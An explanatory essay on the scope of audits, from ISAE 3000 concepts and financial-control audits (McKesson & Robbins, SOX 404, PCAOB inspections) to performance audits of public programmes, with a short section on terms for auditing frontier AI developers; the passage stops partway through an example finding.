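# The scope of audit: from financial statements to management systems and safety processes

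## What an audit is and what it can examine

An audit is an independent examination of some subject matter against stated criteria, in which the auditor uses evidence to reach a conclusion and reports it to other people. Auditing developed around financial accounts, but auditors now also examine government programmes, quality procedures and the way companies manage safety. INTOSAI's *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019), which sets out common principles for the world's national audit offices, describes the task broadly as gathering and weighing evidence to determine "whether information or actual conditions conform to established criteria".

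Accountants often use "audit" more narrowly. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Framework for Assurance Engagements* (2022) uses "audit" for an examination of past financial information that gives a high level of confidence, "review" for a less thorough one, and "assurance engagement" for the whole family. The difference is mostly in naming. The wider sense of "audit" is the useful one for safety, because an audit has the same parties and parts whatever the auditor examines.

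### The parties and the parts

The main international standard for audits of anything other than past accounts is ISAE 3000. Its full text is *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013), by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for the accounting profession. Every engagement under the standard has at least three parties. Suppose a supermarket wants to know whether the bread it buys from a bakery is properly baked. The bakery is the auditee, which the standard calls the "responsible party". The supermarket is the intended user of the report. The auditor, or "practitioner", is separate from both. The bakery may use the report too, but it cannot be the only user. The auditee and the user can belong to the same organisation, as when a company's senior management commissions an audit of one of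 its departments.

Besides the parties, an audit has four elements: a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a conclusion. The subject matter here is the bread, but it can be almost anything the auditor can identify and measure consistently.

Criteria are the benchmarks for the measurement. The supermarket's contract might specify that the centre of every loaf reaches 95 °C before it leaves the oven. Under ISAE 3000, criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and "reliable" means that different auditors who apply them in similar circumstances would get reasonably consistent results. A promise to bake "to the highest standards" is not reliable in this sense, because two competent auditors could disagree about whether the bakery kept it and neither would be wrong. The same subject can also have more than one set of good criteria. In an example from the IAASB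 text, one person might measure customer satisfaction by the number of complaints that the company resolved and another by the number of customers who came back within three months, and the two could reach different results for the same shop. Criteria can come from a law, a standards body, a contract or the auditee's own code of conduct.

Evidence is the information the auditor uses to reach a conclusion. INTOSAI lists the usual ways of getting it: inspecting records and objects, watching people work, asking questions, seeking confirmation from outsiders, redoing calculations, repeating procedures, and looking for figures that do not fit the pattern. The auditor needs enough evidence of good enough quality, and more evidence may not make up for poor quality. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2022),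 Malaysia's edition of ISAE 3000, gives some rules of thumb about quality, all with exceptions. Evidence from outside the auditee is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it, the auditor's own observation more reliable than someone else's description, and a note made at the time more reliable than a later recollection.

The conclusion goes into a written report. If the auditor finds no material departure from the criteria, the opinion is "unmodified", or clean in everyday speech. A matter is material if knowledge of it would be likely to influence the users' decisions, so one slightly pale batch in a year probably does not count. There are three ways for an opinion to be less than clean:

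- A qualified opinion is favourable "except for" something specific, such as one product line that failed or one week whose records the auditor could not obtain.
- An adverse opinion means that the failures are both material and pervasive.
- A disclaimer means that the auditor could not get enough evidence to reach any opinion, perhaps because the bakery lost its records. It is not a finding that the bread was bad.

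### Levels of assurance

Assurance is the confidence that the auditor's conclusion gives its users, and ISAE 3000 has two levels. For *reasonable* assurance, the auditor works until the risk of a wrong conclusion is acceptably low. (Accountants divide this risk into the chances that an error arises, that the auditee's controls miss it, and that the auditor misses it too.) The auditor then states the conclusion positively, for example that "in our opinion, the bakery complied with the specification in all material respects." For *limited* assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts more risk, and states the conclusion negatively, reporting that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the bakery did not comply.

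The work behind these two similar-sounding sentences can differ a great deal. In a limited engagement, the auditor may examine fewer items, use quarterly figures instead of monthly ones, and rely mainly on questioning staff and comparing numbers, with little or no testing of controls. If a figure looks odd, it may be enough to ask about it and weigh the answer against what the auditor already knows. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor has to evaluate the design of the relevant controls and do more than ask staff to establish that those controls exist in practice.

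Limited assurance also covers a wide range. At the bottom it need only raise users' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential", and at the top it comes close to reasonable assurance. Auditors do not ordinarily quantify the level, so a reader has to look at the auditor's summary of the work to judge how much assurance a limited conclusion gives. One protection for readers is that an auditor may not switch from a reasonable to a limited assurance engagement partway through because the evidence falls short.

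Reasonable assurance falls short of certainty because the auditor tests only a selection of items, internal controls have limits, and much of the evidence is, in the standard's phrase, "persuasive rather than conclusive".

### Who does the measuring

ISAE 3000 also separates engagements by who measures the subject matter. In an *attestation* engagement, someone other than the auditor, usually the auditee, measures it, and the auditor checks the resulting claim. For example, the bakery states that all its loaves in March met the specification, and the auditor reports whether that is true. In a *direct* engagement, the auditor measures the bread and reports the result. According to INTOSAI, audits of financial statements are always attestation engagements, because management draws up the accounts first, while audits of how well a public programme works are normally direct.

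Attestation makes sense where the auditee knows its own affairs best and has done the measuring properly. *Structuring assurance engagements*, guidance from the British accountancy body ICAEW, adds that an engagement has little point if management cannot support its own claim with evidence. However, the auditee may have a large say in what the claim is. A bakery, for example, could make a claim about its white bread and leave out its rye. The auditor is supposed to consider such gaps before accepting the work, but a reader who sees only the word "assured" may not notice them.

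If the bakery truthfully states that it broke the specification in March, and the terms of the engagement require the auditor's conclusion to address that statement, the auditor can give an unqualified opinion despite the breach, because the statement is accurate. ISAE 3000 allows this only if the auditor's report draws attention to the admission.

### What an audit is not

Auditing overlaps with testing, inspection and certification, and people mix up the names. ISO/IEC (2020), a vocabulary from two international standards bodies, groups these three activities under "conformity assessment". A test determines a property of a thing by a set procedure, such as measuring a loaf's temperature with a thermometer. An inspection examines a particular thing or place, often by eye and on one occasion, such as a walk round the bakery to look for mice. Auditors use tests and inspections as sources of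 evidence, but an audit also requires someone to decide which loaves to test, judge the readings against criteria and answer to a user for the conclusion.

Certification is a body's attestation that an organisation meets a standard. The certifier normally carries out an audit first and issues the certificate on the strength of it, so the audit is the examination and the certificate is what the customer sees on the wall. (Accreditation sits one level up: it is the approval of the certifying body.)

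Consultancy can involve much the same fact-finding as an audit, but a consultant generally works only for the client's benefit, whereas an auditor reaches a conclusion for somebody else to rely on. The consultant also generally agrees the scope with the client, and often recommends changes or helps to carry them out. An agreed-upon procedures engagement falls between the two. In it, an accountant carries out checks chosen by the client and reports the findings without drawing a conclusion. Under the IAASB framework, reports on work of this kind should avoid inappropriately using the words "assurance", "audit" or "review".

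"Evaluation" is the loosest of these words. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, uses it for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. The paper uses "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. Under its definition, an audit can include both.

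### An output, a control and a system

The IAASB framework lists many things that an auditor can examine: past and forecast finances, an organisation's performance, the capacity of a building, computer systems, internal controls, and compliance with rules. For safety, the important distinction is between an *output audit*, which examines results, and a *process audit*, which examines how an organisation produces and controls its results. The bakery has both kinds of audit. A process audit can cover a single control or a whole management system.

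To audit the output, which is the bread, the auditor probes loaves from several batches and compares the readings with 95 °C. This tests what the supermarket cares about almost directly. But probing makes a loaf unsellable, so the auditor tests a few and generalises to the rest. The readings also do not cover tomorrow's batch or any danger that the auditor did not think to measure, such as a piece of glass in a loaf.

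An internal control is a procedure meant to prevent errors or misconduct, or to detect and correct them. In this bakery, the control is the oven-temperature log. The baker on shift must read the oven thermometer every half hour, write down the figure, and hold back the batch if it is below 220 °C. The auditor has to assess the control's design, meaning whether the rule would keep underbaked bread from leaving the building if people followed it, and its operating effectiveness, meaning whether people did follow it over the whole period. The auditor might assess both without examining any bread. If the thermometer hangs in the hottest corner of the oven, the design is flawed even if the records are perfect. If the thermometer is well placed, the auditor picks dates across the year, including night shifts, compares the entries with the oven's electronic memory, and looks for the batches that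 the bakers should have held back after low readings. The auditor would also need an explanation for six months of entries in the same ink, all at exactly 225 °C.

The bakery's food-safety management system consists of the linked policies, duties, training, checks, records and reviews by which it tries to keep its bread safe. The log is a small part of this system. An auditor examining the whole system asks how the bakery decided which hazards needed a control, who has the authority to stop production, what happened after the last complaint, and whether the managers changed anything as a result.

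An audit of the system can find a missing control that an audit of the oven log would not. Suppose the bakery starts making a sesame loaf. The log works as well as before, and an audit of it will find no problems, even though sesame may now be getting into the plain loaves and endangering people with allergies. A working food-safety system should lead someone to list the new hazard and add a cleaning step between batches, and an audit of the system can check whether that happened. The drawback is that a system audit examines the safety of the bread less directly. "Managers review hazards and act on them" is several steps away from "this loaf is safe", and the criteria are less exact, because deciding whether a review is adequate takes more judgement than checking a temperature against 95 °C.

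### Terms for AI developers

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Brundage and colleagues set the threshold at models no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general capability tests, so which companies qualify changes as the field advances. They include companies that substantially extend the capabilities of an existing model, but exclude those that only build products on someone else's model.

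A *safety framework* is a frontier developer's published policy on how it assesses severe risks and which safeguards it applies at each level of risk. An auditor can use the framework as criteria and check whether the company did what its own policy requires. But the developer wrote those criteria, and vague wording in them causes the same problem as the bakery's "highest standards". Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge companies against regulation and industry best practice too. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, instead of the accountants' two, to grade how much confidence such an audit can give.

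A *model evaluation* tests what an AI model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can find and exploit security flaws in software. It examines the output of the developer's work, which is the model itself. Questions about controls and management include whether the developer runs its evaluations early enough and whether a bad result can delay a release.

### From the process to the result

According to the Malaysian Institute of Accountants edition of ISAE 3000, an auditor's conclusion about a process ordinarily covers only the period examined. Even when the conclusion is favourable, the auditor offers no view on whether the process will keep working, since changing conditions can make its controls unsuitable and people can become careless about following the rules.

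A supermarket that reads a clean opinion on last year's oven log can believe, with high but not absolute confidence, that the log was a sensible check and that the bakers kept it and acted on it last year. To believe that this morning's bread is safe, the supermarket must also assume that the bakers still do so and that there are no dangers the log doesn't cover. The auditor vouched for neither assumption. Every audit of a process leaves some gap like this between what the auditor vouched for and whether the result is sound, and the gap matters more when the result is harder to test than a loaf of bread.

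## Financial statements and the controls behind them

The audit of company accounts began as an output audit. A Victorian auditor compared ledger entries with the invoices and receipts behind them, traced the entries from one book to the next, and added up the columns again. An auditor who followed a well-known British textbook of 1881 examined every transaction, and the advice was the same in 1910. (Many auditors in fact checked only some of them, but did not like to admit it.)

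By about 1900, American auditors were moving from checking everything to checking a selection. Matthews (2006), drawing on interviews, questionnaires and old textbooks, reports that the bookkeeping audit stayed typical in Britain until the 1960s, and that the auditor often did much of the client's accounting too. Auditors then turned to sampling and to the "systems approach", in which they examine the client's procedures and rely on them if they seem sound. Matthews attributes the change to the growth and professionalism of the companies. A large company has too many transactions for an outsider to check one by one, but it also has trained clerks, approval rules and people who check each other's work. Good internal controls give an auditor who checks only some of the entries a reason to believe that nothing large is wrong with the rest.

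### What the books of McKesson & Robbins did not show

The fraud at McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, came to light in 1938 and showed how far an auditor could go wrong by checking records against other records. The American Institute of Accountants (1939), the profession's national body, summarised the testimony for its members. At the end of 1937 the company reported $44.3 million in stock and $25.8 million owed by customers, but about $19 million of this total, more than a quarter, did not exist.

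Three brothers allegedly ran the scheme under assumed names while serving as the company's president, assistant treasurer and head of the stock department, and a fourth brother allegedly took part from outside the company. They invented a foreign trade in crude drugs, in which five Canadian suppliers supposedly stored the drugs, a sales agency sold them abroad, and a private finance house collected the money. All of these firms were dummies. The company's ordinary clerks received forged invoices and shipping notices and recorded them alongside genuine transactions.

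The auditors spent 21,000 hours on the 1937 audit. They checked the customers' balances against the ledgers, compared drug prices with those in trade journals, and saw that customers seemed to pay soon after the year end. They also received letters about the stock directly from the suppliers. The papers matched because the same people had forged them. But the auditors did not inspect the drugs or write to the customers to confirm what they owed. The president had asked them not to write, and they thought the foreign accounts were in such excellent condition that it was unnecessary.

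The scandal "shocked the accountancy profession into breathlessness", according to a *Journal of Accountancy* editorial quoted in Henselmann and Hofmann's *Case 1*. Attending stock counts and writing to customers soon became standard procedure in American audits. Lawyers for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, also asked at its hearings whether accountants should establish that a client's system of internal checks was adequate and that staff were following it. Auditors now call these two questions design and operating effectiveness.

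However, better attention to controls might not have been enough to prevent the fraud. The company's controller testified that it would have been impossible without collusion between the president, the assistant treasurer, the head of stock and someone outside the company. Requiring two people to check each other's work gives little protection when they are brothers committing the fraud together.

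### How controls reduce the checking of figures

Auditors express the trade between examining controls and examining figures in the *audit risk model*:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material misstatement arises, control risk is the chance that the company's controls miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's own checks of the figures miss it too. Audit risk is the chance that all three happen and the auditor gives a clean opinion on accounts that are materially wrong.

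The auditor can assess inherent risk and control risk but cannot change them, so the auditor does enough checking to bring detection risk down to the level that the target for audit risk allows. Suppose that target is 5% and the auditor cautiously sets inherent risk at 100%. If tests of the controls support a control risk of 50%, the allowed detection risk is 5% ÷ 50%, or 10%. If the controls are better and control risk is 20%, the allowed detection risk rises to 25%, and the auditor can check fewer invoices.

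The saving depends on the auditor assessing the controls correctly. If the auditor assumes a control risk of 20% when it is really 80%, and so accepts a detection risk of 25%, the actual audit risk is 80% × 25%, or 20%, which is four times the target. Most auditors also work with judgements such as "low" and "high", and percentages can make these look more exact than they are. The three risks can also rise together. A president who forges invoices makes a misstatement more likely, defeats the controls, and corrupts the papers the auditor will check. For reasons like these, auditors have to do some direct checking of every material account, however good the controls appear.

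### What a sample of 59 can establish

To assess control risk, the auditor has to find out how often people follow a control. For example, a company may require a manager to approve every payment above $10,000. The auditor picks 59 such payments at random and finds that a manager properly approved all of them.

If 5% of all payments lacked approval, each payment picked would have a 95% chance of passing, and the chance that all 59 in the sample passed would be 0.95 to the 59th power, or about 4.8%. If all 59 do pass, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the control fails less than about 5% of the time, meaning that a higher failure rate would produce a sample with no failures less than once in twenty tries. With one failure in 59, the auditor can only say with the same confidence that the rate is below about 8%, and would need a sample of 93 with no second failure to get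 back to 5%.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what good controls save. Suppose that a misstatement would be material if 5% of the company's invoices were false, and the auditor wants enough invoices to have a good chance of meeting at least one false one:

| Control risk | Allowed detection risk | Invoices to check |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no reliance on controls) | 5% | 59 |
| 50% | 10% | 45 |
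| 20% | 25% | 28 |

Real samples vary with the size of the amounts and the kind of test, but the direction is the same.

These calculations assume that the auditor picks at random and recognises any failure, but a payment to a dummy company counts as a pass if a manager signed it. The method also needs a control that operates often. A company that counts its stock every quarter has only four counts a year, too few for a sample of 59, so the auditor has to judge how well people carried out each one.

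### Controls as a subject of their own

Up to this point, the auditor examines controls to reach a conclusion about the accounts. American law gradually made the controls a subject in their own right. In the 1970s, hundreds of American companies admitted to questionable payments, many of them bribes to foreign officials, and some had hidden the money in false ledger entries. Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which prohibited such bribes and required public companies to keep accurate books and maintain internal accounting controls that give "reasonable assurances" about their transactions. A company could now break the law by having poor controls, but the Act did not require anyone to publish an opinion on them.

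An opinion on controls also needs criteria, which most American companies take from COSO, a committee of five accounting and finance bodies that published its framework for internal control in 1992 and revised it in 2013. COSO divides internal control into five components: the control environment (roughly, whether the people in charge take honesty and oversight seriously), risk assessment, control activities such as approvals and stock counts, information and communication, and monitoring. The framework covers a company's operations and its compliance with laws as well as its reporting. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) explains that controls over financial reporting are only one part of internal control.

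Congress introduced the requirement for an opinion on controls in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the collapses of Enron and WorldCom. Under section 404, management must assess the company's controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies the outside auditor must also give an opinion on them. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes standards for the auditors of public companies and inspects their work.

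The requirement for an auditor to assess a company's financial controls has always been contentious because of its cost. It now generally applies to companies with at least $75 million of shares in public hands, according to Mondaq's *The SEC's Proposed Simplification Of Filer Status*. In May 2026, the SEC proposed limiting it to companies with at least $2 billion of such shares and five years on the public market. Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal* reports the SEC's estimate that this would exempt about 81% of companies, which make up only about 6.5% of the market by value of publicly held shares. Georgiev (2026), a law professor, objected in a letter to the SEC that Congress had meant lighter rules for new companies to be temporary, and that the proposal would make them the permanent default.

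### How an auditor examines the controls

The PCAOB's current standard for this work is *AS 2201*, which derives from *Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007). *AS 2201* calls for an *integrated audit*, in which the auditor plans one set of tests to support two opinions, one on the accounts and one on the controls.

The auditor works from the top down, starting with the financial statements and the overall risks to them. The auditor next examines the controls that operate across the whole company, such as oversight by the board's audit committee and any safeguards against senior managers overriding the rules. The auditor then identifies the accounts in which a material misstatement is reasonably possible and considers what could go wrong in each. For a drug wholesaler today, these accounts would certainly include stock, where one risk is that someone records stock that does not exist.

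To see where this could happen, the auditor usually does a *walkthrough*, following a single transaction from its start to its entry in the accounts. At the wholesaler, the auditor might follow one delivery of antibiotics from the purchase order to the loading dock, the warehouse software and the ledger, using the same documents and screens as the staff. The auditor also asks people what they are supposed to do, and perhaps what they would do if a delivery arrived ten boxes short. The aim is to find where a necessary control is missing or badly designed.

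The auditor needs to test only the controls that matter most to the risk. At the wholesaler, one might be a quarterly stock count by employees from outside the warehouse. Its design is flawed if the counters never visit the outside depots where the company keeps some of its drugs. To test how it works in practice, the auditor finds out whether the counts took place and whether the counters had the authority and competence to do them properly. The standard ranks the evidence from weakest to strongest: asking people (never enough by itself), watching them, inspecting the documents, and repeating the control.

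The auditor needs less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works, although a control can be effective without being perfect.

The opinion on the controls applies to the last day of the company's financial year. Suppose the wholesaler adds the depots to its counts in September. If the new procedure runs long enough for the auditor to test it, the wholesaler can get a clean opinion on its controls in December, even though the count was defective for most of the year. The auditor may still have to consider the months before the change for the opinion on the accounts.

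### Material weakness

If the company doesn't fix the count, the auditor has to decide how serious the gap is. A *material weakness* is a deficiency, or a combination of them, that leaves a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to prevent or catch a material misstatement in time, whether or not one has happened. If the depots hold $10 million of drugs and that amount is material to the accounts, the gap can be a material weakness even if no drugs are missing. The gap may not be a material weakness if another control makes up for it, such as regular visits by internal auditors thorough enough to notice a shortage of that size.

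Under AS 2201, a company with even one material weakness cannot have effective controls. It can still get a clean opinion on its accounts, because the auditor can check the figures directly, for example by going to the depots and counting the boxes. An adverse opinion on controls therefore does not necessarily contradict a clean opinion on the accounts.

The standard lists some signs of a material weakness: fraud of any size by senior management, a correction of earlier accounts, a material error that the auditor found and the company's controls would have missed, and ineffective oversight by the audit committee. The first three usually come to light only after something has gone wrong. The auditor has no duty to search for deficiencies less severe than a material weakness, so a company with a clean opinion may still have faults in its controls.

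### Whether the opinions give warning

An opinion on controls is most useful to investors if it warns them before the accounts turn out to be wrong. *The Internal Control Explosion* (Maijoor, 2000), a research review published two years before Sarbanes-Oxley, concluded that many claims about internal control's value for corporate governance still needed study. Section 404 made one such claim testable by producing thousands of published opinions that researchers could compare with later events.

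*How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) examined companies that had restated their accounts, meaning that they had published corrected versions, and whose errors could be linked to weaknesses in their controls at the time. Every control report that accompanied the original, wrong accounts should therefore have disclosed a weakness, but only 32.4% did. In the rest, management and, where it gave an opinion, the auditor had called the controls effective. The proportion of companies that disclosed their weaknesses also fell over the years of the study, so a decline in reported weaknesses was not good evidence that controls were improving.

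Rice and Weber found patterns in which companies failed to report their weaknesses. Companies were less likely to report a weakness if they were large, needed to raise money, were clients of the largest audit firms, or paid their auditor more for non-audit work, which can affect the auditor's independence. They were more likely to report one if they were in poor financial health, had had problems before, had recently changed their auditor or management, or had audits that involved more effort. This pattern suggests that some people had reasons not to look hard for weaknesses, or not to disclose those they found.

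The 32.4% figure covers only companies that restated, and the authors caution that it may not hold for weaknesses that never lead to a restatement. It also doesn't measure how often a clean opinion is right across all companies, most of which never restate. Hindsight probably makes the opinions look somewhat worse than they were, because a company that has just corrected its accounts can hardly claim that its controls were effective. Even so, the reports gave no early warning of the errors that did occur in about two out of three cases.

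A later study by the same two researchers and Biyu Wu found a similar pattern. According to figures from the American Accounting Association, 659 companies restated their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010, and 134 of them had reported material weaknesses beforehand. Of the 525 that had not, 314 acknowledged weaknesses when they restated. Thus only 30% of the companies that admitted a weakness at some point (134 of 448) did so before restating. The study also compared what happened to the two groups afterwards, and Global Compliance News reported the result under the headline *Study Disclosing Internal Control Weaknesses May Backfire* (2015). If companies that disclose weaknesses early do no better than those that don't, or do worse, they have little reason to disclose them.

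### What inspectors find in the auditors' files

The PCAOB's inspections offer more recent evidence of a different kind. Inspectors read parts of the files for a selection of a firm's audits and report those in which they believe the auditor lacked enough evidence for an opinion on the accounts, the controls or both. *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (Thomson Reuters, 2025) gives deficiency rates for the four largest audit firms, the "Big Four", of 12% in the 2020 inspections, 16% in 2021, 26% in both 2022 and 2023, and 20% in 2024. The rate fell to 8% in 2025. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Flook, 2026) reports much higher rates that year for the next two firms, 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton.

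The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) gives an example of such a deficiency. Inspectors reviewed 64 Deloitte audits and found serious deficiencies in three. In one of these, at a consumer goods company, the auditors had not tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices the company used to record revenue in some of its business units. In one of the 64 audits, and in two the year before, Deloitte relied too much on controls because it had tested them poorly, and so collected too little evidence about the figures. In the audit risk model, this is the danger of setting control risk too low.

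A deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the accounts were wrong. Inspectors often cannot tell whether they were, because they see the auditor's files but have no direct access to the company's books or managers. Inspectors also choose most audits because those audits look risky, so the deficiency rates do not describe all of a firm's work, and the PCAOB cautions against comparing the rates between years or firms.

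The size of the fall in 2025, from 20% to 8%, has made some people suspicious. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that the earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%, and that random variation would produce a fall this large about once in 14,000 times. Meanwhile, the SEC had cut the PCAOB's budget and replaced all but one of its board members. The post suggests that the board or the SEC may have removed findings at the firms' request, but calls this speculation about a confidential process.

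The evidence does not settle whether the largest firms' audits improved or inspectors became more lenient towards them. The inspectors chose Deloitte's audits by nearly the same mix of methods in 2024 and 2025, so a change in that mix does not explain its low figure. The high rates at BDO and Grant Thornton show that inspectors had not become lenient with every firm, but they are equally consistent with favouritism towards the largest firms and real improvement by those firms. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) reports that the board said in October 2026 that quality had continued to improve across public company audits generally, but the board's own leniency is in question.

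### The expectation gap

Even a properly conducted audit can disappoint people who expect more than the auditor undertook to do. Accountants call this difference the *expectation gap*, and it is most troublesome over fraud. An auditor seeks reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud, but many readers take a clean opinion to mean that there is no fraud. At Wirecard, a German payments company, the audit firm EY gave clean opinions for years before the company admitted in June 2020 that €1.9 billion of cash, supposedly in trust accounts in the Philippines, probably did not exist. EY said that it was the victim of an elaborate fraud, while its critics replied that checking a bank balance is one of the most basic audit procedures. The critics seem to have the better argument about the cash, because auditors had known since McKesson & Robbins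 that when a third party abroad supposedly holds an asset, they need to confirm it by a route the client does not control. But no procedure will catch every conspiracy, and opinions on controls may also add to the misunderstanding. In Accountancy Age's *Risky business*, the accounting professor Michael Power warned that such opinions could create a new expectations gap by projecting "unrealistic images of control".

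## Public programmes and value for money

Accurate accounts and sound financial controls do not show that the money achieved anything. A ministry could spend $20 million insulating homes that were already warm, record every dollar correctly and get a clean audit opinion. Public auditors therefore also carry out *performance audits*, which examine whether a programme or public body works economically, efficiently and effectively, and whether it could do better. This is close to the definition in INTOSAI's *ISSAI 3000 Performance Audit Standard* (2019), the main international standard for these audits. In Britain and Canada, people often call them "value-for-money" audits.

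INTOSAI divides public-sector auditing into financial, compliance and performance audits. In a financial audit of the insulation scheme, the auditor checks whether the ministry's accounts show the $20 million fairly. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the ministry followed the rules, for example by holding a competitive tender and paying only for eligible homes. In a performance audit, the auditor checks whether the homes now use less gas, and whether the ministry could have saved as much gas for less money.

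American auditors classify audits slightly differently. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, treats compliance as one possible objective of a performance audit. GAO's *Types of GAGAS Engagements* lists compliance alongside assessing a programme's results, assessing its internal controls, and forecasting what might happen under different policies.

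Programme evaluation is harder to separate from performance audit because the two use many of the same methods. They differ mainly in what they assess. INTOSAI's *Evaluation of Public Policies* describes an evaluation as an assessment of how useful a policy is, without a focus on any one administrative unit. An evaluator of a home insulation programme might conclude that the country should subsidise heat pumps instead. A performance auditor usually takes the decision to insulate homes as given and asks how well the ministry carried it out. Some audit offices do both kinds of work.

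### How state auditors gained the mandate

Government auditors, like company auditors, began by checking paperwork. After Congress created GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, in 1921, its clerks in Washington checked vouchers, the forms that justify individual payments. During the Second World War, the clerks received more vouchers than they could check, and by 1945 the backlog was about 35 million. GAO then left most of this checking to the agencies and examined their controls.

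In the 1960s, federal spending on poverty, health and education grew, and members of Congress wanted to know what it achieved. Congress told GAO in 1967 to examine the antipoverty programmes, and in 1970 to review the results of government programmes generally. In 1972 GAO published its first government auditing standards, known as the Yellow Book, which divided a full audit into finances and compliance, economy and efficiency, and programme results.

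Canada's Auditor General Act of 1977 gives the auditor a narrower role in assessing results. The Auditor General can report that the government spent money without due regard to economy or efficiency. On effectiveness, however, the Act refers to cases where the government lacked satisfactory procedures for measuring and reporting it, and where such procedures were reasonable. A Canadian auditor of the insulation scheme would therefore audit the process, by checking whether the ministry measures gas savings properly, rather than audit the output by reading the gas meters.

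Also in 1977, INTOSAI's member audit offices adopted the Lima Declaration, which states that performance audit is as important as the traditional audit of legality and accounts. The declaration does not bind governments, but it gave auditors an agreed text to cite when they asked their parliaments for wider powers.

Britain's National Audit Act of 1983 created the National Audit Office and gave its head an explicit power to examine the economy, efficiency and effectiveness with which departments use their resources. The same section of the Act bars the auditor from questioning the merits of a department's policy objectives, so a British auditor could criticise the ministry for insulating the wrong homes, but not for wanting to cut gas use. INTOSAI applies a similar limit to decisions of the legislature, depending on each office's mandate, but lets the auditor examine whether flaws in a law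 prevented a programme from working.

### Economy, efficiency and effectiveness

INTOSAI's *ISSAI 300 Performance Audit Principles* (2019) defines the "three Es":

- *Economy* means keeping the cost of resources down, while still getting them on time and in the right quantity and quality.
- *Efficiency* means getting the most out of those resources. It concerns the relation between what goes in and what comes out.
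- *Effectiveness* means meeting the programme's objectives and achieving the intended results.

Suppose that the ministry insulates 10,000 homes at an average cost of $2,000, and that the law behind the scheme sets a target of cutting the homes' gas use by 20%. The auditor finds the following:

| | Measure | Benchmark | Scheme | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Cost of materials per home, same quality | $1,000 in similar schemes | $900 | Pass |
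| Efficiency | Homes insulated per crew per week | 4 in similar schemes | 5 | Pass |
| Effectiveness | Fall in gas use due to the scheme | 20% target | About 6% | Fail |

The last figure is harder to work out than the other two. Gas use in the insulated homes fell by 10%, but it also fell by 4% in similar homes outside the scheme because the winter was mild. The scheme therefore accounts for only about six percentage points of the fall.

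The same fault can also produce a good score on one E and a bad score on another. If the crews worked quickly because many of the lofts already had insulation and needed little work, the ministry should not get credit for their speed.

### Choosing the question

A performance auditor first has to choose what to examine, whereas a company's auditor knows from the start that the work will end in an opinion on the accounts. Under ISSAI 3000, the topic must be significant, auditable and within the audit office's mandate, and the office should look for topics where an audit is likely to do the most good. A topic is auditable if suitable methods and criteria exist and the auditor can get the information. But a lack of reliable information, such as a ministry not knowing how much gas it has saved, can itself be a reason to choose a topic, because it probably indicates a problem.

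The auditor then does a preliminary study and breaks the main question into parts that do not overlap and together answer the whole. ISSAI 3000 describes three approaches, which auditors can combine:

- In a *result-oriented* audit, the auditor compares what happened with what was supposed to happen. For the insulation scheme, the question is whether gas use fell by 20%. This is easiest when a law or strategy states the aim clearly.
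- In a *problem-oriented* audit, the auditor starts from a problem that people agree exists, such as high heating bills in homes that the scheme covered, and looks for its causes. A clear target is not necessary.
- In a *system-oriented* audit, the auditor examines whether the ministry's management works properly, including how it selects homes and whether anyone checks the installers. The auditor can do this even when the programme's intended results are vague.

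The auditor may revise the questions as evidence comes in. This is useful in an unfamiliar programme, but it could also let an auditor drop a question whose answer was dull or favourable. GAO's auditors may be unable to change questions that a statute or congressional committee has set, which would be one check on this.

### Setting criteria where no rule supplies them

The 20% target in the example came from the law. Often there is no such figure, and the auditor has to find another basis for judging the programme. The 2024 edition of GAO's *Government Auditing Standards*, the current Yellow Book, suggests other sources: the agency's own goals and policies, technical standards, expert opinion, results in earlier years, accepted business practices, contracts, and the performance of comparable bodies. This edition applies to performance audits that begin on or after 15 December 2025.

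Each source of criteria can mislead. An agency may have set itself easy goals. Results may be better than last year's and still be poor. A comparable scheme may have had an easier job, perhaps because it worked in older houses with no insulation. The auditor has a stronger case if several sources support the same standard. Where a law or policy prescribes the criteria, GAO presumes that they are suitable unless something indicates otherwise.

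Under ISSAI 3000, the auditor must discuss the criteria with the audited body but remains responsible for the final choice. The criteria need not all be set at the start, since the auditor may learn during the work what good practice looks like. INTOSAI counts developing criteria among the contributions a performance audit can make. A ministry that had never considered how to choose homes for insulation might benefit from a sensible rule, whatever the auditor concluded about its past choices.

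### The four elements of a finding

Under the Yellow Book, auditors develop a finding by establishing its criteria, condition, cause and effect, as far as the audit's objectives require them. The criteria are what should be the case, and the condition is what is the case. The cause explains the difference between the two, and the effect is the actual or possible consequence of that difference.

Suppose that the auditor of the insulation scheme wants to know why it missed its target. No law says how the ministry should select homes, but comparable schemes inspect each loft before approving the work, so the auditor adopts this practice as a criterion. The rest of the finding might run as follows:

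- **Condition:** The ministry inspected no lofts beforehand, and 7,000 of the 10,000 homes already had good insulation.
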